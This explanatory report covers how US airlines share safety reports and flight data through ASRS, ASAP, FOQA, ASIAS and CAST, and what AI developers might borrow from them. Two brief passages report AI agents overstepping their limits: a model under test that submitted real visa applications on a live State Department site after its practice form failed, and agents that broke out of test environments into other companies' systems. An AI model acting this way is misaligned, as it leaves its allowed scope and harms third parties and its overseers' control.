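# Noncompetitive safety information sharing in aviation and nuclear power, and its transfer to AI developers

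## What does it mean for rival companies not to compete on safety?

US airlines compete on price, routes and schedules, but they tell each other about near misses and pool their crews' incident reports and recorded flight data. US nuclear operators have exchanged operating experience since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident through their own organization, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In both industries, the exchange depends on a noncompetition norm, a shared understanding that companies do not treat safety knowledge as an advantage over rivals.

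Aviation companies don't guard their safety procedures as trade secrets. Dennis Murphy, an airline pilot with a background in accident investigation, explains why this is surprising in Econlib's *The Regulator as an Industry Ally*. Airlines, manufacturers and unions spend millions of dollars a year on safety procedures, a single accident can be catastrophic for a company, and a good safety record is a competitive advantage.

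Murphy also gives an example of what happens when safety knowledge stays inside one company. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 struck a small mountain 25 miles from Dulles International Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that the causes included unclear charts and terminology for the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly avoided the mountain. United's internal safety program caught the error and sent a correction to United's pilots, but TWA had no access to it. Nothing in Murphy's account suggests that United was trying to gain an advantage over TWA.

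James Higgins, an aviation professor at the University of North Dakota, gives the best-known statement of the norm in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2024). He traces it to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which industry, labor and government organizations formed in 1997. By his account, the members decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety and that the industry would share its safety data openly. He does not describe how they reached that decision or what would happen to an airline that broke the norm.

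### Three things the norm can mean

Higgins's description covers three practices: keeping safety out of advertising, sharing safety knowledge, and adopting the same fixes. An airline could do any one of these without the other two, and the evidence for each is different.

Not competing on safety is easiest to observe in advertising. Higgins asks his readers when they last saw an airline claim to be safer than another. *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, by the economist Ian Savage (2012), found that airlines usually do not allude to their safety record against rivals in advertisements and press statements. *Is There Really a No.1?* (Millam, 2016) reports that airlines at the top of published safety rankings don't boast much about it either. But this silence is weak evidence of cooperation, because even an airline that kept all its procedures secret would have reasons not to advertise its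 safety. Savage also notes that comparable airlines in the same region usually have statistically indistinguishable records, so an airline that claimed to be safer than its closest rival would have trouble proving it. An advertisement about crashes might also put people off flying altogether.

A company gives up more when it shares knowledge, because that knowledge is useful to its rivals. The sharing is also less open than Higgins's wording implies. Since 2007, a US program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) has pooled data from many operators. Each operator still owns the data it submits, and other participants can't look at it directly. Airlines receive the resulting analysis, along with benchmarks for comparing their own flights with anonymous industry data. They speak more freely at InfoShare, a twice-yearly meeting where, according to Econlib, carriers and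 labor groups discuss high-risk events and the measures they took against them. The norm therefore obliges airlines to share safety lessons, but not to open their files to competitors.

Adopting the same fixes goes a step further, since a company can listen to a lesson and then do nothing. In 2006 an airliner took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed. Airlines then began to install moving map displays and runway warning systems in their cockpits without waiting for a rule, which would have taken years, according to *The Key to Safety*, a speech on the website of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The FAA was arguing for voluntary compliance at the time, so it had a reason to pick a successful example. Some common standards are less voluntary. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, makes an operational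 safety audit a condition of membership, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit.

An airline can still spend more on safety than its rivals, or do it better, but under this norm it should share what it learns with them.

### Near misses, names and promises

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a driver running a hidden red light at an empty crossing. If somebody admits to it, people can learn as much about the hidden light as they would from a collision, without anyone being hurt. United's approach to Dulles in 1974 was a near miss.

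People and companies hesitate to admit mistakes under their own names. De-identified data are reports or records from which someone has removed the names of people and companies. Unlike an anonymous report, which never had a name on it, a de-identified report starts with one, so the recipient can ask the sender questions before removing it. Removing names does not always hide the source, however. If only one airline flies a certain aircraft into a certain airport, those details identify the airline. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents with AI agents, describes the same trade-off: categories must be fine enough to separate different kinds of incident, but rare combinations of categories can identify the party involved.

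A trusted intermediary is a body, neither regulator nor rival, that receives confidential reports, removes the names, and passes on the lessons. Similarly, shops that want to know whether they pay normal wages, without showing each other their payrolls, can each give their figures to one accountant, who tells them the average. For ASIAS, the intermediary is the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government. NBAA (2017), the trade association for business aviation, called MITRE a "trusted third party" that reassures operators with privacy concerns. ASIAS stresses that MITRE has no commercial interest in the data.

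A safe harbor is a legal promise that reporting a problem will not by itself bring punishment or liability. It resembles a parent's promise not to punish a teenager for phoning for a lift home after drinking, which doesn't protect a teenager who drives home drunk. In the speech *InfoShare Works*, the FAA pledged to de-identify what airlines divulge and not to use it against them. A pledge by officials is weaker than a law because the next officials can drop it, but the United States has both. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that special legislation lets regulators accept airlines' data without having to act on every possible mistake they find there. A safe harbor can also cover mandatory reports. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, the European Union's Regulation 376/2014 makes some aviation reports mandatory and others voluntary. The regulation combines both with compulsory de-identification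 and with "just culture", the principle that people should not suffer for honest mistakes but should still answer for gross negligence.

### Sharing is not the same as reporting

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which AI companies exchange some safety and security information, distinguished between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response in its slides for a government workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Discussions of AI safety often use the first two terms interchangeably.

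| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight by an authority | Containment and repair |
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Between many parties, both ways | One way, usually from company to authority | Between the parties involved, both ways |
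| Main actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

A recent case shows the difference between incident reporting, incident response and information sharing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts an episode that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic told the government about this itself, which is incident reporting, even though no harm had resulted. Later in October, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices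 on preparing for and responding to incidents, which belong to incident response. Information sharing would mean Anthropic's engineers telling their counterparts at other companies how the test setup let the model reach a live website, so that the others could check their own setups.

A company can meet all its reporting obligations to an authority without sharing any lessons with its rivals. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organization GovAI, criticizes the European Union's AI rules for not requiring developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. Reporting and sharing can also interfere with each other. The slides at NIST warn against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting obligations, because an engineer who fears that talking to a colleague at another company will count as formal notice to a regulator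 is likely to say less.

### Why one company's experience is not enough

Serious accidents are now so rare in US aviation that an individual airline can learn very little from them. In 2024 Higgins put a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. The Flight Safety Foundation observes that, with so few accidents to investigate, safety staff have turned to data from normal flights. They look for precursors, the events that tend to come before an accident. Higgins's example is a runway approach that is growing riskier because aircraft arrive too fast and poorly aligned.

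Precursors are more common than accidents, but many are still too rare for one company to study. For example, if a precursor occurred once in every 500,000 flights, an airline with 500,000 flights a year would see it about once a year, while a group of airlines pooling data from ten million flights a year would see it about twenty times.

The gap is wider than those two figures suggest. If events occur independently and at a steady rate, the single airline has a 37% chance of seeing none in a given year and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. If a change in procedure then doubles the rate, the airline should expect two events a year instead of one, but it sees that many often enough in ordinary years that it cannot tell anything has changed. The pool's count would rise from about twenty to about forty, and at the old rate a count that high would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand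 years.

Suppose also that one precursor in a hundred ends in a crash. On average, an airline that learns only from its own crashes will then wait a century for its first lesson, while the pool as a whole has a crash every five years. The Flight Safety Foundation gives traffic growth as a reason not to settle for today's accident rate, because if the number of flights doubles at the same rate of accidents per flight, the number of accidents doubles too.

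People in aviation saw the case for pooling data before ASIAS existed. In Datamation's *Air travel safety has come a long way*, an official on an earlier FAA-linked project said that airlines kept their data to themselves, and that pattern-finding software would work better with data from several airlines. According to MITRE, 46 airlines now contribute to ASIAS, and together they account for over 99% of US airline operations.

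The calculation assumes that flights at different airlines are similar enough to count together and that all the airlines record the event in the same way. A national average can also hide a hazard specific to one airport. And the calculation shows that the industry gains from a pool, but not that each airline gains by contributing. In the example, an airline that contributed nothing could still learn from the other 9.5 million flights if the pool let it see the results. A reader raised this objection in the comments on Murphy's Econlib article, asking why a self-interested airline would not join in name only, hold back its best ideas and take everyone else's. Another reader asked how anyone would know if airlines were doing that. Murphy answered that sharing on this scale had to grow organically with the regulator's help, which leaves both questions open.

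### Why people now point AI companies to these industries

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the leading American developers signed a White House accord on AI safety practices in September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which is best known for its chips.

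Interest in aviation and nuclear power as models for these companies predates the accord. A literature survey, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), found scholars studying how both industries report and investigate incidents, with a view to similar arrangements for AI accidents and near misses. The matter became more pressing in 2026, when AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of testing environments and into other companies' systems. In one case GovAI describes, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 15 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some accidents were unavoidable with a new technology. The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) reported that he named the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, as models worth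 copying. In October Akhil Bhardwaj wrote in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that the largest AI firms increasingly see themselves as "hostages of one another", and he held up the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint.

These people have different models in mind. Altman named two government agencies. Higgins wants an AI counterpart to CAST, which brings companies and regulators together, because AI companies seem to him to be working on safety individually, as early aviation firms did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a confidential reporting system that NASA runs for the FAA, and Bhardwaj looks to an industry that policed itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are themselves exploring a self-regulatory body, which they would model on the US regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms rather than on aviation or nuclear power,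 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

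## How do airlines share safety reports and flight data?

Suppose an airliner comes in to land too high and too fast. A controller has kept it high for longer than usual, and the crew, hurrying to descend, exceed a speed limit without noticing. Pilots call this an unstable approach because the aircraft is close to the runway but has not yet settled at the right speed, height and alignment. The crew should go around, breaking off the approach and trying again. Instead they land, and the aircraft stops safely with less runway to spare than usual.

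In the United States, a near miss like this can leave four records. The pilots can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs. They can also report it to their own airline through its Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Equipment on the aircraft records speed and height whether or not anyone files a report, and the airline may analyze the recording in a Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) program. The airline can also send de-identified copies of the ASAP report and the recording to ASIAS, where analysts combine them with data from other airlines.

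| | ASRS | ASAP | FOQA | ASIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the record | NASA | The airline | The airline | MITRE |
| Who may see it | Anyone, after NASA removes the names | A committee of airline, union and FAA | The airline, and anyone it chooses to show | Members see their own data and industry totals; approved study teams see more |
| Details removed | Everything that could identify the reporter or others | Names, before wider use | Crew and company, before the data go to ASIAS | Crew, company and aircraft |
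| Protection | The FAA waives penalties, on four conditions | No FAA action if the committee accepts the report | No use in FAA enforcement, except for crimes and deliberate acts | No punitive, commercial or competitive use |

### The report to NASA

The FAA started a reporting program in April 1975, and by August NASA had agreed to handle the reports. According to the FAA's current guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA expected to receive more information if a different agency took in the raw reports and protected the people in them. Anyone who sees a hazard can report it, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants.

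The form includes a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's staff check whether the report describes an accident or a crime. If it does, they forward it to the authorities with the name still attached, and NASA warns people not to send such reports. For any other report, the staff can use the strip to contact the pilot with questions. They then date-stamp the strip and return it without keeping a copy, and delete anything in the report that could identify the pilot or other people involved. After that, they promptly send any urgent hazards to the FAA. The public can search the resulting database, as the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General noted in *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009). The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

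The pilot should keep the returned strip, because the FAA may hear about the flight from somebody else. A regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, forbids the FAA to use the report itself in an enforcement case. It doesn't stop the FAA from building a case on radar data or a controller's account and finding that the pilot broke the speed limit. The FAA will then waive the fine or the suspension of the pilot's license if the case meets four conditions:

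- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot lacked the necessary qualifications or competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the day when they knew or should have known about it.

The waiver removes the penalty but not the finding that the pilot committed a violation. That finding counts against the pilot under the third condition, so a pilot who has used the waiver once generally has to go five years without another violation before using it again.

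In the example, the FAA's waiver more clearly covers the speed violation, because the crew didn't notice that they had exceeded the limit. If the captain recognized that the approach was unstable and deliberately continued to land, and that choice broke a regulation, the waiver might not cover it. The waiver also doesn't restrict what the airline may do to its own pilots.

### The airline's review committee

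An Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) report goes to people who can arrange to retrain the crew or rewrite the airline's procedures, which NASA cannot do. The FAA and the airline set up the program by signing a memorandum of understanding, usually together with a union. A manager at the airline logs each report and passes it to an event review committee made up of a representative of airline management, a representative of the employees and an FAA inspector. The committee members often know who wrote the report. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the manager should give them complete reports but may remove the names.

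The committee decides whether to accept the report and what the crew should do about the problem. It works by consensus, meaning that each member finds the decision acceptable, even if some would have preferred a different one. Managers and union leaders should not overrule their representatives on the committee. If the members cannot agree on a report that involves an apparent violation, the FAA's inspector decides alone whether to accept it, so the airline and the union cannot outvote the regulator on whether a pilot receives protection.

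Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee who sent it. The committee might ask this crew to practice going around in a simulator. The training would not appear in their personnel files or official training records. If they failed to complete it to the committee's satisfaction, they would lose their protection and the FAA could investigate.

The committee can also address causes other than the crew's actions. If several pilots report that controllers keep them high on the same approach, it can recommend that the airline change its procedures for that airport. If the airline declines, the ASAP manager records the reason.

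The committee excludes reports of reckless conduct, intentional violations and anything an employee did outside the job, though it can make an exception for a pilot who broke a rule to deal with an emergency in flight. It also excludes reports of what the FAA calls the "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. If a pilot reports one of the Big Five, both the FAA and the airline may use the entire report against them. When the committee excludes a report on other grounds, the FAA may take only basic facts from it, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, and must then do its own investigation.

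Since 2018, federal law has presumed that an ASAP report qualifies unless the committee finds otherwise. The FAA has also relaxed its deadlines, so lateness no longer counts against the sender if ASAP reports are the FAA's only evidence of an event.

If only one of the two pilots reports, the committee may invite the other to report too. If the second pilot doesn't do so in time, the FAA can investigate that pilot while the one who reported keeps the protection, so each has a reason to report first. Pilots may not have to write a second report for NASA, because an airline can arrange to forward copies of its internal reports.

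The airline may not use an accepted report to discipline the pilots, but it may still discipline them based on information it obtained independently, such as a complaint from someone else who saw the landing. This exception later caused conflict between airlines and their pilots.

### The aircraft's own recording

Unlike ASRS and ASAP, FOQA doesn't depend on somebody noticing a problem and deciding to report it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* defines it as an FAA-approved program for routinely collecting and analyzing digital data from flights. Staff download the data from the aircraft, and analysts look for exceedances, which are measurements outside set limits. They might find that the aircraft in the example was 25 knots too fast as it crossed 500 feet. They would need the pilots' reports to learn that a controller had kept it high, or that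 the captain had thought about going around.

Airlines don't have to run a Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) program, and those that do don't have to seek FAA approval. But only an approved program brings legal protection, according to the FAA's guidance for operators, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance*. Under the 2001 rule that created this protection, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program*, the FAA will not use data from an approved program in an enforcement case against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

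In return, the FAA planned to require aggregate data from participating airlines so that it could monitor trends, according to its proposal for the rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2000). It also reserved the right to base new safety rules on the data, so an airline's data could lead to new obligations for the airline even if it never led to a fine.

Aircraft record flight data automatically, but the data airlines collect can be incomplete because sensors fail and transmissions break off. One airline told auditors for the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) that it captured only 60 to 75 percent of its data each month because it didn't have enough maintenance staff to download the rest.

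### The shared pool

From these records, the airline learns a good deal about its own unstable approaches but nothing about other airlines'. ASIAS was set up in October 2007 to fill this gap. By its own account, it started with memoranda with seven airlines. The Inspector General's 2013 audit lists 11 original members, while MITRE has written that four airlines initially agreed to share data, so the sources may be counting different stages of joining. More than 220 operators have now signed, including 45 commercial airlines, 161 general aviation and charter operators and 17 helicopter operators. ASIAS held fewer than one million flight recordings in 2007. By the time of the FAA's report to Congress (2020), it held more than 31 million, along with 500,000 safety reports.

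An airline joins by signing a memorandum with MITRE, not with the FAA. Before submitting anything, the airline removes its own name and the names of its crews. MITRE then checks the quality of the data and stores them, so the FAA doesn't have them. Jeff Mittelman, an engineer at MITRE, told the Flight Safety Foundation in 2015 that this arrangement also avoids requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets members of the public ask for federal records.

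Removing names, however, made it harder to match records from the same flight. To understand the approach in the example, an analyst would want to compare the flight recording with the pilots' report, the radar track and the weather. Matching them requires the identifying details that ASIAS promises to remove. Members agreed to this matching, which ASIAS calls fusion, only in 2015. Under its procedures, ASIAS encrypts and removes the identifying details before analysts work with the combined records. An analyst can then see that an unidentified aircraft was too fast, that its pilots complained about a late descent, and that traffic below had kept it high.

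A board of government and industry representatives, including airlines, manufacturers and unions, oversees how analysts use the data and approves each study. Members may use what they learn only for safety. Mittelman listed commercial, competitive, punitive and litigation purposes as forbidden, and members also may not discuss the data on social media. An airline that advertised its good results in ASIAS would break the terms on which it joined. It would also have no ranking to cite, because members never see a named rival's figures.

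ASIAS has given its members benchmarks since 2010. A safety manager logs in to a secure website and compares the airline's rate of some event with the combined rate for similar airlines. Suppose the airline has 12 unstable approaches per 1,000 landings at one airport. If similar airlines average five, the manager should look at the airline's own training and procedures. If they also average 12, the cause is probably the design of the approach or how controllers handle traffic there, which the airline can't fix alone.

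In *No Turning Back* (Rosenkrans, 2011), Michael Basehore, who managed ASIAS, said the pooled recordings could identify airports and procedures that seemed to produce more unstable approaches than others. Monitoring also showed that an earlier safety measure encouraging pilots to go around when an approach was unstable needed further work. Individual operators also use the website to answer their own questions. Steve Charbonneau, who managed aviation training and standards for a corporate flight department, used it to study the risk of overrunning the runway at Chicago Midway Airport and find which runways were worst.

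The comparison works better for recordings than for written reports. Airlines put similar events into different categories, so MITRE translates their reports into a common set. But MITRE can't correct for people choosing whether to report. An airline with many reports may have more hazards, or its pilots may be more willing to report them. MITRE therefore treats the reports as signs of a possible risk and checks them against data that doesn't depend on voluntary reporting.

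Membership figures can also overstate how much flight data ASIAS has. In 2013, members accounted for 95 percent of US airline operations, but ASIAS had flight recordings for only about 41 percent. Some members had no FOQA program, and some older aircraft lacked the equipment. ASIAS had no recordings for certain small aircraft types that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year. MITRE judged the overall sample large enough to find trends, and considered the missing airlines and aircraft types a bigger problem than the total number of flights. The number of recordings has more than tripled since 2013, but the current membership figure of 99 percent of operations still doesn't show how many flights ASIAS can examine.

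Airlines outside ASIAS get much of the benefit. Jay Pardee, then an FAA adviser, told Rosenkrans that non-members had access to most of the information through InfoShare meetings, trade associations and the safety changes that followed. Members received it earlier and took part in the studies. This gives airlines less reason to join than if non-members were shut out, but it lets non-members learn about hazards found in members' data.

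In 2024, ASIAS joined the United States Aerospace Safety Team (USAST), also called the U.S. Aviation Safety Team. According to the *USAST FAQ*, separate groups for airlines, private flying, helicopters and drones still draw up voluntary safety changes, but the USAST now coordinates their work through a national register of hazards. One aim is to shorten the time between finding a hazard and acting on it. The need for better coordination is clear from the NTSB's (2026) investigation of the midair collision at Washington, which criticized a lack of proactive data sharing and analysis at the FAA and the US Army.

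ASIAS began developing and introducing modernized capabilities in 2025 but has published few details about them. In 2013, the FAA planned to improve the system's ability to predict risks in stages through 2018. By 2021, it did not expect to integrate these capabilities fully until 2025 (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2021).

### What the law protects

According to AVweb's *FOQA*, pilots and airlines resisted flight data programs because they feared that the FAA might punish them and that the data might be obtained by the public through FOIA or by lawyers for civil lawsuits. US law addresses the first two fears more fully than the third.

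Protection from punishment has a different legal basis in each program. FOQA's protection comes from a regulation, section 13.401 of the federal aviation rules. For ASRS, section 91.25 forbids the FAA from using the reports, but the waiver of penalties appears in guidance that the FAA says lacks the force of law. ASAP's protection rests mainly on FAA policy and the signed memorandum, although Congress strengthened it in 2018 with the presumption that reports qualify. A future FAA could change its guidance more easily than a regulation, but it would risk losing the reports.

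Two statutes limit disclosure to the public. The older one, *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* (49 U.S.C. § 40123), dates from 1996. It forbids the FAA to disclose voluntarily submitted safety information, but only if the head of the FAA finds that disclosure would discourage people from submitting it, that the information helps the agency do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety and security duties. Part 193 of the aviation rules implements the statute, and the FAA issues an order for each program, such as *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022). An ASAP report loses this protection if the committee rejects it.

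Congress added a more direct ban in 2012. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 44735*, the FAA may not respond to a FOIA request by releasing voluntarily submitted ASAP reports, FOQA data, or the ASIAS studies that draw on them. The ban doesn't require a finding by the head of the FAA, and it doesn't cover information stripped of everything likely to identify the people or companies that submitted it.

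In May 2024, Congress extended both statutes. Section 40123, which already bound other agencies that receive information from the FAA, now also binds third parties. Section 44735 now covers other federal agencies.

Both statutes restrict the FAA and those who receive information from it, but if passengers sue an airline, neither statute forbids the court to order the airline to hand over its own copy of a pilot's report. ASIAS members promise not to use the shared data in litigation, but passengers are not party to that agreement.

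### How distrust eased, and where it came back

These protections developed over decades, usually in response to someone's reluctance to share information. The FAA brought in NASA in 1975 so that pilots could report without giving their names to the agency that might punish them. In 1996 it proposed a Global Aviation Information Network to encourage voluntary sharing between airlines around the world. It issued its first guidance on ASAP in January 1997. According to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, ASAP was still a test program for one airline's pilots in May 2000. By early 2009, 73 airlines had joined.

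By then ASAP was being criticized from two sides. Some critics thought it too lenient. In January 2006 a contract mechanic died in El Paso, Texas, while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours the pilots asked the committee to accept the accident into ASAP, and it agreed. An FAA inspector complained to the Inspector General, whose 2009 audit found that the FAA's representative on the committee had once flown for the airline. He had also given the airline confidential information about the complaint. The pilots received letters of warning, and FAA investigators recommended a $55,000 penalty for the airline.

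The auditors argued that ASAP should exclude accidents, as ASRS does. The program exists to uncover events that would otherwise stay hidden, and the authorities investigate accidents anyway. The FAA's 2020 guidance does not list accidents among the grounds for excluding a report.

Many pilots thought the program too harsh and regarded extra flight tests and simulator sessions as punishment, even if the committee called them something else. Pilots and airlines also disagreed about whether an airline could discipline a pilot for an event it learned about from a source other than the pilot's report. Delta's pilots left their program in December 2006 over such disputes and returned in January 2009 at the FAA's urging. Pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways also ended theirs. By May 2009, US Airways had a new agreement with its pilots and American was working on one.

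The 2020 guidance still allows an airline to use independent evidence. It also lets any party leave a program at any time and for any reason, although reports already under review keep their protection. This gives a union some leverage, because an airline that uses reports to punish the employees who file them may stop receiving reports.

ASIAS had to overcome distrust between companies as well. According to the FAA's report to Congress, participants would not share anything sensitive until the organizers had settled the rules for protecting and de-identifying data. Ed Walsh of MITRE recalled that even after decades of work for the FAA, MITRE had to show the partners that it could keep their data anonymous and still find something useful in it. In 2015 Corey Stephens, an FAA analyst, said that ASIAS had lost members to mergers and bankruptcy, but none over misuse of data. Stephens was recruiting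 new members at the time, so he had an interest in saying this, but airlines have kept joining and the largest ones have stayed.

Confidentiality has also kept useful information from the FAA's own inspectors. In 2013, only about 70 FAA accounts had access to the confidential part of ASIAS. The Inspector General surveyed inspectors and analysts who oversee airlines, and 74 percent of the 292 respondents who knew something about the system thought that national trends from it would improve their work. An inspector could learn, for example, that other airlines were having trouble with an aircraft type also flown by the airline they oversee. The FAA had promised to provide such trends by 2010 and later postponed this to 2015, but in 2021 the auditors found that inspectors still did not have them. De-identified trends would not expose any single airline, but FAA officials had told the auditors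 that the data were never meant for monitoring airlines, and that the airlines had joined on that understanding.

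## How does shared data change aviation, and has it made flying safer?

Pooled data can show that crews at several airlines are making the same mistake, but someone still has to choose a remedy, pay for it and carry it out. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which now operates within the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, has done this work for US airlines. It was founded in 1997, after 13 major accidents in 30 months had killed 841 people on US airlines. A White House commission had just challenged government and industry to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years.

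### How CAST chooses what to fix

Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST, described its method in AeroSafety World (2007). The members listed US airline accidents from 1987 to 1996 that had killed someone or destroyed an aircraft, and sorted them by type. They began with the three deadliest types, which were controlled flight into terrain (a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground), approach-and-landing accidents, and loss of control in flight.

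CAST then set up a joint analysis team for each type. The team on flight into terrain studied ten well-documented crashes from several countries. It reconstructed the sequence of events in each and noted what people had done wrong or failed to do, even if the accident report had not mentioned it. For every problem, the team proposed fixes, which CAST calls interventions, and estimated how well each would prevent such crashes. By November 1998 it had 106 interventions.

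An implementation team then assessed whether engineers could make each intervention work, whether somebody could pay for it, and whether it would fit into normal operations and be ready in time. The team also preferred interventions that didn't need a lengthy rulemaking and that the public would accept.

The best interventions become safety enhancements, which are specific changes with a plan for who will do what, by when and at what cost. Many proposals are dropped or merged along the way. For accidents in which an aircraft runs off the runway, CAST started with 274 recommendations from earlier reports, reduced them to 75 interventions and ended with seven enhancements and one research plan.

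Nobody can order a CAST member to carry out a safety enhancement. But each organization sends senior officials who can make commitments on its behalf, and members expect one another to do what they have agreed. They keep their discussions confidential and pass on sensitive data only with the owner's consent. A separate, permanent team compares projects across accident types and tracks their progress. By March 2016, members had completed 68 of the 96 enhancements (CAST, 2016).

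CAST's *Airplane State Awareness Joint Safety Implementation Team* (2014) sets out the scoring. An earlier team had studied 18 accidents and incidents in which pilots lost track of their aircraft's speed or of how far it had pitched or banked. The implementation team scored each proposed intervention for feasibility, multiplied that by the earlier team's score for effectiveness, and set the cutoff at 4.7. A powerful intervention that is hard to carry out can therefore fail while a weaker one that airlines can adopt soon passes. For example, an intervention with 4 for effectiveness and 1 for feasibility would score 4 and fail, while one with 3 for effectiveness and 2 for feasibility would score 6 and pass.

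Eighty-one interventions scored above the cutoff of 4.7, and the team combined them into 11 enhancements. The ranking had a natural gap at that score, but the cutoff was also partly a matter of judgment, because the team wanted a reasonable balance between aircraft design, training and airline operations.

One of the 11 enhancements was for airlines to install a low-speed alert on some existing aircraft, following instructions that manufacturers had already published. Dangerously low airspeed had played a part in eight of the 18 events. The team predicted that all 11 enhancements together would cut the risk of such accidents by about 70% by 2018 and 80% by 2025, with benefits worth six to ten times the cost. It valued the prevention of one fully fatal crash at about $1 billion, based largely on the $9.1 million that the Transportation Department assigned to each life.

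### One enhancement from data to fix

Flaps are panels that pilots extend from the wings before takeoff to get more lift at low speed. If the crew forgets them, the aircraft may fail to climb. CAST learned from ASIAS and from talks at the InfoShare meetings that crews were attempting takeoffs with the flaps retracted, according to CAST's *Procedures for Takeoff Configuration* (2022). CAST asked ASIAS for a study, which confirmed several cases of aircraft lining up on the runway with flaps retracted.

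In 2014, the FAA issued its first alert to airlines based on ASIAS data. CAST then formed a joint team that included Airbus, Boeing, the pilots' union and airline representatives. Airline flight data showed that airlines whose crews set the flaps after starting to taxi were about four times as likely to have an attempted flaps-up takeoff as airlines whose crews set them earlier, according to *SE227*, an entry in SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety.

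An airline would have had trouble finding this in its own data, because if all its crews set the flaps at the same point, it has nothing to compare. The pooled data included airlines with both procedures. Comparing them helped the team decide what to investigate, though it wasn't an experiment, and airlines that set flaps late may differ in other ways.

The team asked airlines to review their procedures and to make sure that crews who set the flaps late check them. It did not ask every airline to set the flaps earlier. Crews sometimes have a good reason to wait, such as slush on the taxiway. The team also asked the FAA to consider the problem when revising the tables crews use to work out how long de-icing fluid lasts, and asked manufacturers to review the procedures they recommend.

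According to SKYbrary, surveys by airline associations indicated that airlines had done their reviews, and the FAA's tables for the winter of 2017–2018 were to carry new wording. The manufacturers reviewed their procedures and changed nothing. These actions count toward completing the enhancement, but they don't show that flaps-up attempts fell, which is harder to establish.

### What Boeing, Airbus and the engine makers contribute

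Boeing and Airbus each have a seat on CAST, while the large engine makers share one. In 2007 Pratt & Whitney held the shared seat, with General Electric as its alternate. By 2016 General Electric held it and also represented Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce. CAST's *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)* (2018) shows the same arrangement. These companies compete for the same engine orders, so letting a rival represent them on safety takes some trust.

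The manufacturers mainly contribute engineers. The implementation team on loss of control included people from Boeing, Airbus, the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer, and two makers of cockpit equipment. A Boeing specialist co-chaired the analysis team that preceded it, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. These engineers know which changes are possible on an existing aircraft and what they would cost. Manufacturers also attend InfoShare, where the talks are mostly about operations, but aircraft design often underlies the problems discussed.

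They also contribute changes to aircraft design. The loss-of-control team wanted three features in new designs: protection against banking too steeply, an alert that guides pilots out of a steep bank, and a display that shows the outside view as it would look on a clear day. For existing designs, it asked manufacturers only to study whether such features were feasible. Some of the technology might not be in wide use until 2035, so the team expected training and procedures to provide most of the benefit for two decades.

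CAST depends heavily on what manufacturers tell it about their own products. After the flaps study, CAST asked manufacturers to add features that help crews set the flaps correctly. They replied that their new designs already met the intent of the request, and CAST's *Aircraft Design Features to Facilitate Proper Takeoff Configuration* (2020) marks the work as complete. They may well have been right, but they were judging their own aircraft.

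### A changed approach at Denver

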